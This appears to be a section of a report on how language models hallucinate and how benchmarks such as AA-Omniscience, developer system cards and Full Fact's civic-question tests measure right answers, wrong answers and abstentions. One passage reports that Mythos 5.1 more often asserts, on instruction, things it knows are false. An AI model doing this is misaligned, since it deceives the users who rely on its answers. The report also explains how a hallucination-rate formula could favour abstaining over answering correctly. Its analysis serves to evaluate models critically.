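Associated errors seem to come from much the same process as correct recall. Part of that similarity follows from the definition, because the researchers defined these errors by their dependence on the name. But the errors also resembled correct recall when the researchers disturbed the activations at the name or at the last token, and they had used neither test to classify the errors.

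Cheang and colleagues sorted subjects into three bands by Wikipedia page views. Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors in the top band, which covered roughly the most popular third of the scale. Famous subjects probably come up more often in people's questions than in a list of random facts, so these errors may be more common in everyday use.

Alexander's account therefore fits some errors much better than others. When a model invents a birthplace for someone it has never read about, its activations usually differ from those during recall, but it answers anyway. *Ghost Tracks* reports a similar difference in preliminary work, with several candidate answers competing inside the model when it hallucinates and one dominating when it is right. Steering experiments on Gemma suggest that models can act on such signals. "Shameless guess" is a fair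 description of these invented answers, as long as "knowing" means only that the model has a usable signal.

It describes the Obama error poorly, since the available signals there look much as they do when the model is right. The signals may still differ somewhat, because Claude's "known answer" features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, and some detectors did slightly better than chance on associated errors. There is even less support for calling either kind of error a lie. When Kazei stopped Qwen from refusing, it mostly gave wrong answers, so it had not been refusing questions it could answer correctly.

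## What tests of released models show

Many of the training and activation experiments used small open models, because researchers had to retrain them or inspect their activations. The models most people use are larger and closed, so outsiders can only ask them questions and score the replies. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published a large test of this kind, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025 and revised it in October 2026.

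### How AA-Omniscience works

The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues used a program based on OpenAI's GPT-5 to write them from authoritative publications. The program also rewrote questions that were ambiguous or that only a reader of the source could answer, and deleted those it could not repair. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The team tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the set was hard enough.

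Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt asks for just the answer, or a clear statement that the model does not know or needs more context or tools. The prompt ranks abstaining above a wrong answer but does not state the penalty for a wrong answer, so it is not an open rubric. A model that answered only when it was 90% sure would be following the prompt reasonably, but it would miss out on points because the net score favors answering whenever confidence is above 50%.

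Another language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did. One example in its instructions is the question of who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. In the sample reply, the model says it does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the grader must mark the reply "not attempted", the same grade it would give a reply that named no one.

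Artificial Analysis reports accuracy, the net score (originally called the Omniscience Index) and the hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that are not correct. It runs the test once per model. When Jackson and colleagues ran it ten times on a sample of models, the net score barely changed.

The October revision, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the revision leaves out questions that had become too easy to separate models, and that most models therefore score lower. The change affects accuracy, net score and hallucination rate differently. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Removing 30 of the questions it got right lowers its accuracy from 60% to 43% and its net score from 40 to 14, but leaves its hallucination rate at 50%.

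Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions, so developers could train on them. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. Memorising the public questions does not seem to be a general problem, though one or two exceptions might not show up in an average.

### The standings in December 2026

The table shows the top three entries for each figure in early December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 takes three places in two rows because Artificial Analysis lists each reasoning setting separately.

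| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 79% | Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh), 78% | Claude Fable 5.2 (high), 77% |
| Net score | Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 67 | Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh), 65 | Claude Fable 5.2 (high), 64 |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium), 4% | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% | LFM3-1.7B, 8% |

Fable, the model with the most knowledge, is missing from the last row. Its net score is 12 points below its accuracy, so it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. In total, 21% of its responses were not correct, and more than half of those were wrong answers, which gives a hallucination rate of about 57% (between 51% and 63%, because the published figures are rounded). But Fable was right on about 87% of the questions that it got either right or wrong, so a user would not often see one of those errors.

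Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of the questions, whatever its accuracy. Its net score cannot be above Fable's third-place 64, so its accuracy is at most about 66%. It therefore gave fewer correct answers than Fable, but also at most a third as many wrong ones. The lower accuracy could reflect either less knowledge or more withheld answers.

As with the invented models A, B and C, which model is better depends on the penalty. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, Fable scores 79 − 36 = 43, and Carbon would beat it with an accuracy of 50%. Above a threshold of about 87%, Fable would score less than a program that never answers.

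LFM3-1.7B has about 1.7 billion parameters. Its third place is not very surprising, because Jackson and colleagues found that larger models tend to have more factual knowledge but do not consistently hallucinate less. A model can have a low hallucination rate without much knowledge, or even much ability to recognise what it doesn't know. Suppose a model would get only a tenth of the questions right if it answered them all, and it answers ten in every hundred, chosen at random. It gets one right and nine wrong, and abstains on 90. Its hallucination rate is 9 out of 99, or about 9%, although it cannot tell which questions it can answer correctly.

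The hallucination rate can also rise when a model answers more questions correctly, a defect that matters more as models improve. Fable gave approximately 79 right answers, 12 wrong answers and 9 abstentions, so 12 of the 21 responses that were not correct were errors, a rate of 57%. If it had replaced one abstention with a right answer, the rate would have been 12 out of 20, or 60%.

This affects the company's main ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience supplies 15 of the 100 points in its overall Intelligence Index, with 10 for accuracy and 5 for 1 minus the hallucination rate. The table applies those weights to small changes in Fable's results.

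| Right / wrong / abstained | Hallucination rate | Points out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 79 / 12 / 9 | 57% | 10.04 |
| 80 / 12 / 8 (one abstention becomes right) | 60% | 10.00 |
| 80 / 11 / 9 (one error becomes right) | 55% | 10.25 |
| 79 / 11 / 10 (one error becomes an abstention) | 52% | 10.28 |

At this level of accuracy, replacing an error with "I don't know" raises the formula's score very slightly more than replacing it with the right answer. Nobody has shown that a developer has exploited this. The net score does not have this problem, because a right answer always adds a point and never changes the penalty for an error.

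### The launch results, a year earlier

The results from November 2025 are outdated, but they show how differently models behaved under the same prompt. They all use the original 6,000 questions, so the scores are not comparable with those from v1.1. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rate.

| Model (v1, November 2025) | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Net score |
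|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% | 13 |

Only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had positive scores at launch. Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, but it still gave more wrong answers than right ones, so it was not nearly cautious enough.

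Gemini 3 Pro was added to the list soon after its launch and immediately ranked first. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported the result but warned of the model's 88% hallucination rate, the same as that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, but because it also answered more questions correctly, its wrong answers made up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. The Decoder interprets a high rate as a sign of overconfidence. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the test doesn't collect confidence ratings, and a model could also guess while quite unsure.

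When Jackson and colleagues announced the test in November 2025, they noted that Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates. Gemini models were among the worst. A year later, two Gemini models have the lowest rates, while Fable's is above 50%. The tendency to guess is evidently not a fixed trait of one company's models, and it does not necessarily fall as models become more capable.

The original results also varied by subject. GPT-5.1 scored best in business, Grok 4 in health and science, and Claude 4.1 Opus in the other three areas, including law. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A lawyer and an engineer could therefore be right to prefer different models, even if they agreed on how bad an error is.

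### How developers score their own models

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic scores factual questions by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. It reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when asked to answer from memory. The newer model gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. On the AA-Omniscience benchmark, it declined to answer about 2% of the questions.

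Mythos 5.1's net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, fell slightly. The model therefore added slightly more wrong answers than right ones, so a little under half of the added answers were right. That is close to the 50% threshold at which answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The newer model is better for a user who is looking for leads and would accept a 30% chance of being right, but worse for one who needs 75%. A card that gave only accuracy or only the number of errors would have hidden this tradeoff, since both rose.

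The same card reports that another kind of honesty also got worse. Mythos 5.1 more often follows instructions to assert something it knows is false, if it judges the falsehood to be fairly harmless. Better recognition of its own ignorance would not help here, because the model has the right answer and does not give it.

Broad descriptions are harder to interpret. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. A model can hallucinate less by learning more facts or by abstaining more often, but abstaining leaves the user without an answer.

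How often a model abstains can vary a lot from test to test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.8% of AA-Omniscience correctly. Anthropic also tested it in 12 languages on questions from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. It answered 12.1% of these questions incorrectly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2%. If all its other replies were right, it answered about 33% correctly, and about 27% of its replies other than "Unsure" were wrong.

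The summary calls this behaviour well calibrated, but an answer of "Unsure" includes no probability to check against the results. To find out whether the model withheld mostly errors or many answers it would have got right, Anthropic would have to ask those questions again and require a guess, as Zong and colleagues did in the I-CALM experiments.

Developers also choose which tests to report, which prompts to use and which older models to compare against. Readers of a model card can correct for some of this by looking for results on a test that an outside organisation also runs, such as AA-Omniscience.

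### Everyday questions

In 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing chatbots on questions that people are likely to ask them, such as what they are entitled to or whether they need identification to vote. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of a planned series, describes asking leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, which allows up to 70 replies to each question from each model.

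For the first report, the fact checkers marked repeated replies to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report from October, appears to describe the same test and names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

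The charity judges replies on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. It counts admitting ignorance under transparency, which includes communicating uncertainty and acknowledging limitations, and under timeliness, which includes recognising when knowledge may be out of date, rather than scoring it separately.

Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods related to the sensitive civic questions. But the models sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. They also did not always attribute claims to sources clearly, and one model abandoned a coherent answer it had given before.

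These failures would rarely appear in AA-Omniscience, because a program rewrote or deleted its ambiguous questions. Real people asking about a benefit often leave out which nation they live in. The best reply then explains how the rule differs between nations or asks where the person lives. A grader who counts only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions has no suitable category for such a reply.

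A model that learned last year's payment rate from many sources may give that outdated figure with high confidence every time. Repeated sampling would not expose the error, and a probe for familiarity might well classify the subject as known. To catch the error, the model needs to identify the rate as the kind of fact that changes, which is a different skill from identifying an obscure fact it never learned.

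Repeating a test daily also shows that a model's total score on thousands of questions can stay almost constant while many individual answers change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Someone who asks about their entitlements only once may therefore get an answer that would have been different on another day.

Full Fact's test has 22 questions, too few to rank chatbots reliably, and they are specific to Britain. The test is useful for identifying types of failure, but not for estimating how often they occur.

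The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, ran a larger test that covers some of the same ground. It generated more than 22,000 pairs of questions and answers from the UK government's website, gov.uk, and used them to test 11 models for factuality, how often they abstained and how much they wrote. The quality of answers varied greatly within every model, with what the ODI calls a "long tail" of unreliable answers. An average would hide these answers, which matter to anyone who acts on a reply about, for example, Capital Gains Tax.

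The ODI also gave models examples of the kind of answer to write, which is a common technique. The models' answers became shorter but less accurate, and relied more on information that gov.uk did not support. Some of the unsupported statements may still have been true, because the test checked answers against only that website.

### What counting replies leaves open

Counting abstentions does not show why a model abstained. AA-Omniscience's grader uses the label "not attempted" when a model does not know the answer, refuses, asks for context or tools, or returns nothing. Safety refusals and technical failures can therefore count as admissions of ignorance. Even when a model genuinely admits ignorance, it may have detected a gap in its knowledge or learned to decline anything that sounds obscure. The earlier example of random abstention shows that a model can have an excellent hallucination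 rate even if its abstentions provide no useful signal.

The standings also cannot be used to predict how a model would behave if the stakes were different. Recalculating the scores with a penalty of 9 doesn't change the answers, which the models gave to a prompt that mentioned no penalty. Some models might become more cautious if they knew the rule, as Grok 4 did when Kalai and colleagues stated it in their SimpleQA case study. Others might ignore it, like most of the models in RiskEval. Fable may have given its 12% of wrong answers because it couldn't recognise the errors, or because it was willing to guess when the prompt didn't rule that out.

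Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs some knowledge to search well. If a user asks about an "MCP" server, for example, the model should search for "Model Context Protocol" and not another expansion of the letters. They also suggest that cautious models with little knowledge, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit systems with tools, because a model that recognises a gap can look up the answer. This is plausible, but their test allows no searches, so it cannot show whether a model that says "I don't know" when answering from memory would look in the right place or accept a bad result.

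Models seem to be more accurate when they can search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* describes a substantial gap between tasks that allow search and tasks that rely on memory. These are separate tasks, however, so the gap does not show how search would change a particular model's guesses and abstentions. A model that guesses freely from memory might be reliable if it always checks first, and one that abstains readily might still repeat whatever it finds on the first web page.
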